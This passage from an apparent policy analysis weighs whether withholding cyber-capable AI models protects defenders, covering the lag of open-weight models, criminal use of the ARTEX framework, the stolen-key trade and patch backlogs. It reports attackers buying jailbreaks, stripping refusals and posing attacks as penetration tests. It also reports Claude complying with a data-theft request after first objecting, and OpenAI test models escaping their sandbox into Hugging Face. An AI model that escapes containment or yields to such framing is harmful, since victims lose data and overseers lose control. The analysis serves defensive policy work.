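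Some evidence suggests the lag is more than zero. Kimi K3 had no safeguards against working on exploits when AISI and CAISI tested it in July, so Moonshot doesn't seem to have been hiding its ability at that point, and the model still couldn't complete an exploit on ExploitBench. A secret government model could have been far ahead of Moonshot's, but it would have needed a great many chips and some of the same scarce engineers. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people who claim China has hidden advantages tend to mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. She is writing about AI in general, and nobody outside the Chinese government can rule out a specialized hacking model. Still, China's private models are more likely to be weeks or a few months ahead of its public ones.

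American companies have unreleased models too. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. If Chinese companies don't speed up as well, a five-month lag will mean a larger difference in capability next year than it does now.

### The lag against the holds

The evidence supports a lag of about four to seven months for a state that relies on published models. China's lag is probably at the lower end of that range or somewhat below it. A state that steals the weights or gets a partner's login could lag by a few days.

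Anthropic held back general release from February to June 9, a period of three to four and a half months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. If Anthropic is right that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploits, the first published Chinese model to come close arrived five and a half to six and a half months after Anthropic had the capability, and about two months after the hold ended. That lag was longer than the hold, so the hold probably delayed states that depended on open-weight models by its full length. It may have delayed China by as much, unless a private Chinese model was more than two months ahead of Z.ai's public one.

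Any government with enough chips has been able to run GLM-5.3 since late August, so the restriction on the original Mythos's full cyber abilities has lasted longer than other states needed to get a comparable model. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, came out in early November. If they are as far ahead as their predecessors were, and Chinese companies keep publishing their models, other states should have open-weight equivalents between March and June 2027. Withholding either model beyond June would probably do little to slow a state, and it might stop slowing China months earlier.

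## What criminals and unskilled attackers gain from a release

A ransomware gang can't train a large AI model and would struggle to steal one. It uses what it can rent, download or buy from other criminals, so a capability's price and the date it goes on sale matter more to the gang than to a state. Criminals also far outnumber hostile intelligence services. For these reasons, supporters of delay build their case around criminals.

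Unskilled attackers have long depended on tools written by others. Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, gives the example of "script kiddies", who knew little about computers but could run attack programs. The number of potential attackers grew as those programs spread, and he says AI is increasing it dramatically. He adds that most current models, not only the best, can carry out attacks automatically. This is a problem for supporters of delay, because a delay affects only the best models.

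### The price of an attempt

Anthropic's search for new flaws in OpenBSD cost almost $20,000, and a search like that is still expensive for a small-time criminal. Trying to break into a network is much cheaper. In AISI's simulated company network, a full attempt cost between $1.19 and $85, depending on the model.

Criminals may pay even less than the official price for AI models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes research by the security firm Bitsight, which followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. A reseller called CloseRouter listed GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% less than the official price of $1.12. Another seller offered MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. (A key is a code that identifies a customer's account for access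 and billing.) The buyer pastes in the keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight couldn't verify this.

If an attempted break-in costs c, succeeds with probability p and earns V when it succeeds, it pays on average when p × V > c, so the break-even chance of success is c/V. Suppose that breaking into a small company is worth $1,000 to a criminal, and that a human expert's time is worth $50 an hour. AISI estimated that such an expert would need about 20 hours for its simulated network.

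| Who makes the attempt | Cost | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | $1,000 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | 8.5% |
| GLM-5.2, at AISI's cost | $46 | 4.6% |
| GLM-5.2, at CloseRouter's discount | about $2.20 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 0.1% |

The expert would never bother with this company, but someone using discounted GLM could fail hundreds of times and still make money. This calculation leaves out the work of turning access into cash and assumes the discount applies to all tokens. Cheaper models also fail more often, but a weak model at two dollars can still be more profitable than a strong one at eighty-five.

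Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, makes the same argument in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Help Net Security, 2026). Skilled attackers used to be scarce and went after valuable targets, so everyone else faced only routine automated scanning. AI agents make it practical to comb through a minor company's custom applications, forgotten web addresses and old APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), so being obscure no longer protects anyone.

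### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported attacks of this kind on November 24, 2026, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a notice by three of its staff. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks. In these programs, which were originally designed for penetration testing, AI agents search a target for weaknesses and exploit them. The attackers ran the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

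The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists as default or leaked passwords, poorly protected APIs and configuration mistakes. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that they got into organizations' systems and disrupted their work without needing N-days. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before because the frameworks search exhaustively, learn from each failure at once and cost little to run at scale. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

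The FBI had issued its own warning on November 13 about ARTEX, the best known of these frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that a user called Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July and that attackers were using it by August. ARTEX has no built-in model, so the user connects one. When the FBI analysed attacker-controlled ARTEX installations, it found mostly Chinese models, with DeepSeek's Flash family dominant. Those models were capable and fairly cheap, and they showed no observable guardrails when the attacker presented the job as a penetration test. In some break-ins, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim.

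iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI's view that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. It also describes a South Korean case in which police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organizations. The gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. Another attacker used ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. It is unclear how much the attackers already knew about hacking, so the cases are better evidence that a small group can now attack many targets than that a beginner can.

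CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, had used the same free tool, ARTEX, against more than 200 organizations and compromised at least nine. The known success rate, under 5%, would be poor for a human team but may be good for software. By November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to what it called "numerous incidents" involving such tools in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure.

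Attackers had done similar things with commercial models before ARTEX existed. In February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported that an unknown hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, including tax and voter records. The attack began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. The hacker asked Claude in Spanish to find weaknesses, write scripts to exploit them and automate the theft. Claude objected at first but later complied with much of it, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Gambit sells security services, and some of the bodies it named denied that anyone had broken in.

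### Would delaying newer models have helped?

Delaying a release would have done little to stop the autumn attacks. No American developer could have withheld DeepSeek Flash, and attackers can try leaked passwords without Mythos. No one could recall ARTEX either. Its author took down the original on October 8 because of the abuse, but copies and a commercial edition remain available.

Giving software makers a head start wouldn't have helped much either. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox don't protect a company that has left an administrator's password in public code. Such a company needed to look for its own mistakes, which it could have done with the same free tools and cheap models the attackers used.

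RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, noted in September that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed models. That seems to point the other way, but much of the documentation comes from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which can monitor their own services and can't see what someone does with a downloaded model. The FBI looked at the attackers' own installations, so its finding is better evidence about the ARTEX attacks.

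Supporters of delay can cite the same events. The person who attacked the Mexican government used a leading commercial model and had to get past its refusals. About eight months later, attackers were doing comparable work with cheap Chinese models that rarely refused. On this reading, the autumn attacks show what happens when last year's best models become cheap, and releasing this year's best models early would bring the next such attacks forward.

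Better models were only part of that change, however. In an analysis of how attackers use AI, Anthropic predicts that the code built around a model will increasingly set attackers apart. Its example is GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025. The group used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers, but it stood out because it had an AI agent coordinate them. ARTEX put that kind of coordination into a free download. Holding back a model limits what such code can do, but doesn't stop attackers from getting the code.

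That limit may soon matter more. In December 2026, AISI published tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated network called Zero Energy. This network had stronger security controls than the weakly defended one in AISI's earlier tests, and AISI had not planted a route into it. Both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, though he thought many real networks might be less secure than the simulated one.

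In November, the NCSC wrote that best practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. That reassurance depends on criminals having models that work only when someone has made an obvious mistake. Criminals with Astra's full ability might also get into organizations that had followed best practice.

OpenAI began releasing Astra, with safeguards, in September. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, criminals will be able to rent a comparable model between January and April 2027. Releasing Astra without safeguards would have given them Astra itself in September. The estimate is rough. Open models may take longer to match an unusually large jump, and a new open model may at first be too expensive for attackers who prefer DeepSeek Flash.

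A delay of several months is useful, but it is much shorter than the delay in Commey's example, where an opportunistic criminal has no other source and gains almost the full value of a release, q. If the average wait for a comparable open model is six months, the rate λ in his model is 2 a year. An immediate release then adds 0.37q to what such a criminal can expect to have after six months, and only 0.14q after a year. Criminals therefore gain a good deal from an unrestricted release at first, but the advantage fades as open models catch up.

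### Have break-ins surged?

In June 2026, Saxe argued that a shortage of zero-days was not holding attackers back. AI had made new flaws easier to find, so if attackers had been waiting for them, break-ins should already have surged, and he saw no surge. He granted that many intrusions go unnoticed, but thought it hard to achieve anything on a victim's network without occasionally being seen, so a big increase in attacks should have led to at least some increase in sightings.

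June was too early for this test, because few people outside the vetted programmes could yet use a model that was good at writing exploits. Both Saxe and a supporter of the restriction would have predicted the absence of a flood.

The events of the autumn are a better test of his view, and they partly support it. From late August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which by Anthropic's account nearly matched Mythos at exploits. Three months later, the NCSC was still seeing attackers use leaked passwords and misconfigured systems, so they evidently still had plenty of opportunities that didn't require zero-days.

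His broader claim, that attackers can generally break in when they choose, is weaker. If ordinary criminals could already do so, cheap automation would have made little difference to them. But many of them lacked skilled labour, as Murphy and Stone had argued, and the frameworks supply some of it.

Criminals have also wanted a zero-day in at least one case. RUSI's commentary cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing to use a zero-day exploit against many victims at once. Google had high confidence that they had developed the exploit with AI. A flaw like that in widely used software can let attackers into thousands of organizations that have protected their passwords, which ARTEX and a list of leaked credentials can't do.

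Official counts of incidents don't settle whether attacks have increased overall. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* (2025) and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) give the NCSC's totals for three years:

| Twelve months to August | Incidents handled | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|
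| 2024 | not given | 89 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 |

On these figures, serious attacks fell by 61% in the year that Mythos appeared, which is hard to believe. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told a conference in Glasgow that the country was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). At that rate, the count would reach 80 in 20 weeks. A change in how the NCSC classifies incidents would explain the difference. The fall shouldn't count as evidence that AI has done no harm.

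Annual totals also don't separate the months before and after June 2026, when Anthropic began selling Fable 5. The NCSC's year ended on August 31, just before the rise it reported in the autumn. American figures take even longer to arrive. The FBI published its 2025 complaint data in April 2026, with a section on AI for the first time. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that AI-related complaints accounted for $893 million of almost $21 billion in losses, and that the real toll is probably much higher. These complaints mostly concern fraud, so they wouldn't show much about break-ins even if they were up to date.

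If defenders always notice one break-in in five, a doubling of break-ins still doubles the number they notice, and Saxe is right to that extent. Late discovery distorts the trend more. Suppose break-ins double overnight and the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution with an average of three months. After t months, discoveries will have risen by a fraction 1 − e^(−t/3), which is 28% after one month, 63% after three and 86% after six. Someone looking for a surge a month after it began could easily mistake it for ordinary variation.

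The share of AI-assisted attacks that defenders notice can also change. Current frameworks produce a lot of activity that defenders can detect, and security teams have known what to look for since the FBI's warning. Both would raise the count of these attacks even if attackers did nothing new. A careful spy using a zero-day would almost never be counted.

Attackers may also have replaced old tools with AI, in which case AI-assisted attacks could rise while the total stayed flat. On the forums Bitsight followed, discussion of AI grew by 45% while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Police takedowns and moves to private channels probably explain part of that fall, and forum posts are a poor measure of crime. Even Horne, quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, described an "unprecedented rise" in incidents only as a "real prospect" for the coming months.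 There is good evidence that criminals now use AI to break in more quickly and cheaply, but it is still uncertain whether they break in more often overall.

### What safeguards keep from these attackers

Most new models are released to the public with safeguards, so what criminals gain from a release depends on how much of the model's ability they can use. Based on OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary subscriber seems to get a strong general assistant but little help with advanced attacks.

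Attackers' behaviour suggests that such restrictions hinder them. Bitsight saw skilled forum members turning to open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek, which they can run unmonitored on rented servers. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply, and some modify models to remove the refusals. Price matters too, and DeepSeek would attract criminals even if Claude never refused a request.

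Safeguards work less well against simple attacks. Checking whether a company still uses a default password is a normal part of penetration testing, and a classifier can't easily tell a test the company commissioned from an attack. The attacks the NCSC described consist largely of such steps. An exploit for an unknown flaw is easier to recognize, so safeguards are better at restricting the abilities that distinguish the newest models.

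Unskilled users probably have the most trouble with a refusal, because they know too little to rephrase the request. But they can buy a jailbreak from somebody else. Jailbreaking is the most popular AI topic on the forums, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters during Bitsight's study. A jailbreak that works for every request would help these buyers in the same way that ready-made attack programs helped script kiddies, at least until the developer noticed. The developer can then block the jailbreak for everyone at once, which it can't do with a model that people have downloaded.

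A stolen key by itself changes only whose account the requests appear to come from. The thief avoids the bill and, for a while, a ban, but the model can still refuse and classifiers can still screen the requests. Help Net Security's article on the trade in stolen keys describes MONST3R-AI as sidestepping the provider's safety training, which a stolen key alone would not do. A key stolen from a vetted defender would be worth much more, because the provider has already relaxed the safeguards on that account.

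Good safeguards on a released model therefore keep its most dangerous abilities from criminals almost as well as delaying the release would, until an open-weight model catches up or somebody finds a reliable jailbreak. They do almost nothing to protect an organization that someone can already break into with a two-dollar attempt using last year's model.

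## Whether defenders turn extra time into installed fixes

Between April and November 2026, AI models found software flaws much faster than people could fix them. Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing counted more than 134,000 flaws, and by October developers had released about 9,300 fixes. Holding a model back gives defenders more time to deal with the rest, but that time helps only if the people who write and install fixes can use it.

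The security firm SRLabs (2026) made a similar point about an earlier batch of flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. It argued that the number of flaws found doesn't measure the outcome. In open-source software, maintainers still have to accept the report, merge a fix and ship it in a new release. Then everyone who uses the code, including companies that build products on it, has to adopt that release.

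### From candidate to installed fix

Anthropic scans open-source code and publishes a running count of the results. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude finds, before anyone checks it. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce the candidates, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. Glasswing's partners search their own systems, and Anthropic has surveyed some of these partners.

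The open-source figures below come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2. The partners' figures come from CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), which reported the survey in October.

| Stage | Anthropic's open-source scans | Glasswing partners' own systems, April to July |
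|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | no public figure |
| Confirmed | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed | at least 129,000 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, including 3,225 without outside review | no public figure |
| Fix released | 629 | over 9,300, counting fixes for Anthropic's own findings |
| Fix installed | no public figure | no public figure |

In the open-source column, the first delay comes before maintainers hear of a flaw. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. They confirmed 94% of those, though that includes some flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers had received only 1,862 of the confirmed findings, and Anthropic says many real flaws remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

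Sending all the reports at once wouldn't solve this. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Maintainers have released fixes at a fairly steady rate of about 100 a month. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 97 patched flaws out of 1,596 reported as of May 22. Its count of patched flaws had reached 421 by early September and 629 by November 2. Over the same period, maintainers received about 650 new reports a month. At 100 fixes a month, they would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 reported findings that still lack a fix, though many will turn out not to need one.

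Few of these fixes existed when the first hold ended. If maintainers kept to the same rate, they had patched about 150 of the open-source flaws by June 9, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Maintainers made most of the later fixes while the public could buy the model but not its full cyber abilities.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. The average presumably covers only the patched flaws, which were probably the easier ones, so it may understate how long serious flaws usually take to patch.

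Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, thinks the results are even worse. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, only 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard total rose by about 200 in the same two months. The company publishes a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes, which may explain some of the difference, but the two counts don't reconcile. Bruce Schneier had made a similar complaint about the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that there was "something fishy about the data" and objecting that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. By either Garrity's count or Anthropic's, fewer than 2% of the candidates have led to a fix.

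The partners' figures are larger and harder to check. They come from 33 organizations, and Anthropic extrapolates that the true total is at least five times higher. If each of the 9,300 fixes closed one flaw, developers had repaired about 7% of the flaws in the combined count.

Companies can fix their own code faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to accept a report. In the first three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning product, Claude Security, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone could already buy that model, so the result supports critics of delay, who want ordinary defenders to have good tools. It also supports those who say defenders can do plenty of work while a stronger model is withheld.

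Nobody has published installation counts for any of these fixes. Anthropic warns that a flaw listed as patched on its dashboard may still be unfixed on many machines.

### Firefox, Cloudflare, curl and Linux

Four well-known cases had very different results:

| Software | What the model found | Who checked and fixed it | How a fix reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | 271 flaws | Mozilla's staff | Automatic updates |
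| Cloudflare's systems | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious | Cloudflare's staff | Cloudflare changes its own servers |
| curl | One low-severity flaw in the spring, at least six more by November | A small group of maintainers | Every product that includes curl has to update it |
| Linux kernel | 948 potential issues, with patches prepared by OpenAI | Kernel maintainers have to review the patches | Through Linux distributions and device makers |

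Mozilla did best because it controls nearly every step. It has paid engineers and a large automated test suite, which quickly shows whether a fix has broken something else. Firefox also updates itself on most people's computers. In earlier work, Claude found fifty more crashes in Firefox while an Anthropic team was validating and reporting the first flaw. Mozilla then encouraged the team to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one. A project with two volunteers could hardly handle that many unvalidated reports.

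Cloudflare also has the advantage that when it repairs its own servers, its customers are safer without having to do anything. Its team found that Mythos Preview produced fewer false alarms than human testers did. This is probably due in part to the system of checks Cloudflare built around the model. Without such a system, people have to weed out the false findings themselves.

That is roughly what happened at curl. Mythos Preview's first five reports were three false positives, one ordinary bug and one real security flaw. More reports came in the autumn, after Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can use to request a search. Daniel Stenberg received 45. By November he had assessed 25, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity flaws, according to VulnCheck and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Garrity says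 this casts doubt on Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate. But both figures can be right, because the 94% covers findings that outside firms have reviewed, whereas maintainers have to review the scanner's findings themselves.

In the Linux case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber proposed repairs along with its findings, which saves maintainers some writing. They still have to decide whether each repair is correct, and the count of 948 doesn't show how many they accepted. The companies that package Linux then have to test and ship the new kernel. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version, has started letting paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. Those customers get fixes sooner but take on the risk that a fix breaks something.

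More time would therefore help these projects in different ways. Mozilla could use a few extra weeks well because its staff can fix hundreds of flaws in one release. Curl's maintainers had too few people to assess reports, so a longer delay would help them mainly by spreading the reports out. Anthropic could space out its own reports without delaying a model, but once the model was on general sale, anyone could use it to send reports at any rate.

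### What a patch gives away

Once a fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then exploit it against people who haven't installed the fix. Criminals or spies have begun to automate this technique, called patch diffing. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant reported in November that at least one operation no longer needed a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack.

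Installing fixes quickly helps only if attackers don't already know about the flaw. BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* (2026) cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 29% of 2025's known exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws became public. In the autumn of 2026, a suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's vCenter, a program for managing servers, for more than two months before the maker released a fix, so no customer could have installed a patch in time. For the other 71% of flaws in VulnCheck's 2025 figures, there was at least some time between disclosure and the first known attack.

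When attackers began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant machines, CISA gave US federal agencies three days to patch it. Most organizations are much slower. In the survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only about a third of British businesses aimed to install updates within two weeks, and some of those presumably miss that target. Windows Autopatch's seven days is closer to what a well-run company can do with ordinary office computers.

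Some of the delay in installing fixes is sensible, because an update can itself break systems. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that an April 2026 Windows update could send some servers into a restart loop, including those that check employees' passwords. Microsoft issued a correction on April 19, but a company that had installed the update everywhere on the first day might by then have locked out its whole staff.

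The number of fixes has also grown. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November release and more than 5,100 in the year to that point, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Windows administrators install most of these as one package, so their work hasn't grown tenfold. But a bigger package is more likely to break something, and it gives attackers more fixes to compare against the old code.

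Some fixes are also hard to install because nobody knows where the faulty software is. In November, researchers published a flaw in Java, which many business applications run on. Oracle and the OpenJDK project shipped repairs the same afternoon, after details had leaked early. Users then had to replace Java everywhere it was installed, including inside every container image (a packaged copy of an application with everything it needs). Hackaday noted that tools that scan an application's list of components wouldn't find the flaw. This was the second time in two months that details of a flaw found by the same research firm had leaked before the planned date, which is a reason not to count on flaws staying private for long.

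Trailing-edge organizations have less money and fewer people for this work, but Murphy and Stone argue that many also choose to do less of it because they assume no attacker will bother with them. Until recently they were often right, because skilled attackers were scarce. Much of the cost of a break-in falls on customers whose data the attacker steals, so the firm has less reason to prevent it. In the survey, only 40% of British businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after an attack.

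If Murphy and Stone are right, a hold doesn't address the main reason these firms are slow. A company that ignores updates because it expects no attack will probably keep ignoring them during a four-month hold. It benefits mostly from fixes it doesn't have to install itself, such as those for a browser that updates automatically or a cloud service that someone else runs. Murphy and Stone also warn that matching the speed of today's best defenders won't be enough, because attackers will keep getting faster.

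### A worked backlog

Suppose a developer has confirmed 1,000 flaws on the day its model is ready, and software makers release 150 fixes at the end of each month. Suppose also that in each month after a fix comes out, half of the machines that still lack it install it. The table shows the combined effect of fixing and installing on an average machine by the day the hold ends and attackers get the model.

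| Length of hold | No fix exists | Fix released but not installed | Fix installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Two months | 700 | 225 | 75 |
| Four months | 400 | 281 | 319 |
| Eight months | 0 | 124 | 876 |

After two months of delay, software makers have repaired 300 flaws, but the average machine is still vulnerable to 925. That number falls to 681 after four months and 124 after eight. Later months reduce it more because early fixes have had time to spread. In the first few months, delay also increases the number of flaws that attackers can learn about from patches. That number would level off at 300 if software makers never ran out of flaws to repair.

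The eight-month hold looks best, but open-weight models have been reaching comparable cyber ability after about four to seven months. A state or gang that gets such a model in month five can attack any machines still unpatched then, and continuing the hold for three more months does not prevent that.

Speeding up repairs may be easier than lengthening the hold. If software makers released 300 fixes a month, a four-month hold would leave the average machine open to about 360 flaws instead of 681. If the pace of fixes stayed the same but three quarters of the machines still missing a fix installed it each month, instead of half, the average would be about 600. Extra maintainers help more than faster installation while most flaws have no fix, but faster installation helps more once the fixes exist.

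The average also hides the machines that are patched last or never. Suppose half of all machines install every fix within a month and the other half never install any. After eight months, the first group would have closed all 1,000 flaws and the second group none. Attackers could then study a released patch for every flaw on the neglected machines, whereas before the hold they would have had to find the flaws themselves.

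Real open-source maintainers have been slower than the ones in this example. Anthropic has reported 5,087 findings, and maintainers patch about 100 a month, so in four months they patch roughly 8% of them.

Defenders don't have to fix everything, though, because attackers use only a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), according to CyberScoop (2026). The rate for all flaws disclosed in that period was about the same. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws that Garrity attributes to Anthropic.

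Software makers could repair all the flaws attackers would eventually use in the first month if there were only 13 among the example's 1,000 and they knew which ones. They can't know that, but they can start with widely used, internet-facing programs. The model's severity ratings are a poor guide. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

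The low exploitation rate also comes from a period when few attackers had a model that was good at writing exploits. It fits both the critics' view that the danger was exaggerated and the supporters' view that the restriction worked, so it doesn't favour either side. If writing an exploit becomes easy, attackers may use flaws that weren't worth the trouble before.

### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

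Fixing a flaw does the most good if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws those exploits used within a year. *Taking Stock*, a Harvard paper by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of flaws in software such as browsers and Android and estimated the figure at 15 to 20%.

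If flaws are rediscovered at a constant rate, those estimates imply that somebody else would find between 2% and 7% of a set of flaws during a four-month hold. Both studies predate AI systems that can search code on their own, so they mainly show how rare rediscovery was when every search took a skilled person's time.

The rate of independent rediscovery has probably risen. In the notes to a November release, OpenSSH's developers wrote that they had "seen a number of cases" in which another researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already found. They decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger then listed only 202 fixed flaws. Somebody else had found those 18 flaws, or had removed them by accident while changing the code.

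Anthropic has also marked more than 1,650 entries in its ledger as duplicates, which its glossary defines as entries for the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity suggests these duplicates mean that other people are finding the flaws first. They show that Claude often reports one bug several times, which is a nuisance for maintainers, but they aren't evidence that outsiders found it.

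After a general release, attackers can search with the same model that defenders used, so the old rates matter less than how much the flaws found in two searches by similar models overlap. No one has published a good measurement of this overlap, which also affects how soon a fix helps. Suppose attackers turn every patch into an exploit on the day it ships, and would have found a share *o* of the flaws without the patches. Releasing a fix then reduces the expected number of machines they can break into only once the share of unpatched machines falls below *o*.

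In the example above, where half of the remaining machines update each month, fixing a flaw makes users more exposed on average for the first 2.3 months if the overlap is 20%. If the overlap is 80%, the fix starts to help after about ten days. Real attackers ignore most patches, so the period of extra danger is usually shorter. But fixing obscure flaws in software that users rarely update may still do little good for some time, whereas a flaw that any good model would find needs fixing quickly.

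Indirect evidence about the overlap is mixed. Mythos Preview found few flaws in curl, which earlier AI tools had already searched. That is what one would expect if different models find mostly the same flaws and a small, stable program has a limited number of them. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that a fixed system contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders who invest enough can find them all. On that view, defenders might use a head start to do so before attackers begin searching.

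Older research is less encouraging. Landolt and colleagues cite work by Eric Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improved software. He did that work long before AI could search a whole browser, but Firefox's experience suggests he may still be right about large programs. Mozilla had already used Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox when Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws. In November, after Mozilla had fixed those, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81. Some of the 81 may have been new, since Firefox's developers change the code constantly. The rest were already there when Mozilla searched with Mythos Preview, but were found only with OpenAI's later model.

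## What restriction costs the defenders left outside

When a software maker such as Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that runs Windows can install the fix. But only the hospital can change its own weak passwords, close a server left open to the internet, or correct a mistake in a program its staff wrote. Giving software makers early access to a model therefore helps defenders without access only with flaws in shared software, not with these local weaknesses.

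In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that many companies use to store software packages. OpenAI told Artifactory's maker, whose fix can protect every customer. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the break-in used a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processed uploads. Only Hugging Face could fix those weaknesses, and a head start for Artifactory's maker wouldn't have helped Hugging Face do so.

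Attackers use both kinds of weakness, and no one has worked out how much damage each causes. Ee and Kraprayoon cite Mandiant's finding that the four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network. A few manufacturers sell these devices to many customers, so their repairs would help a lot of outsiders. But the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026 relied mostly on leaked passwords and configuration mistakes.

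A flaw in shared software also gets fixed early only if the software's maker has the model. A hospital may keep its patient records in a program from a small vendor that AI companies don't know about and haven't given access. The hospital can't repair the program itself, and Microsoft's access to the model doesn't get it fixed. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the first Glasswing partners were mostly large American firms, although the world also depends on systems run elsewhere.

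### The June suspension

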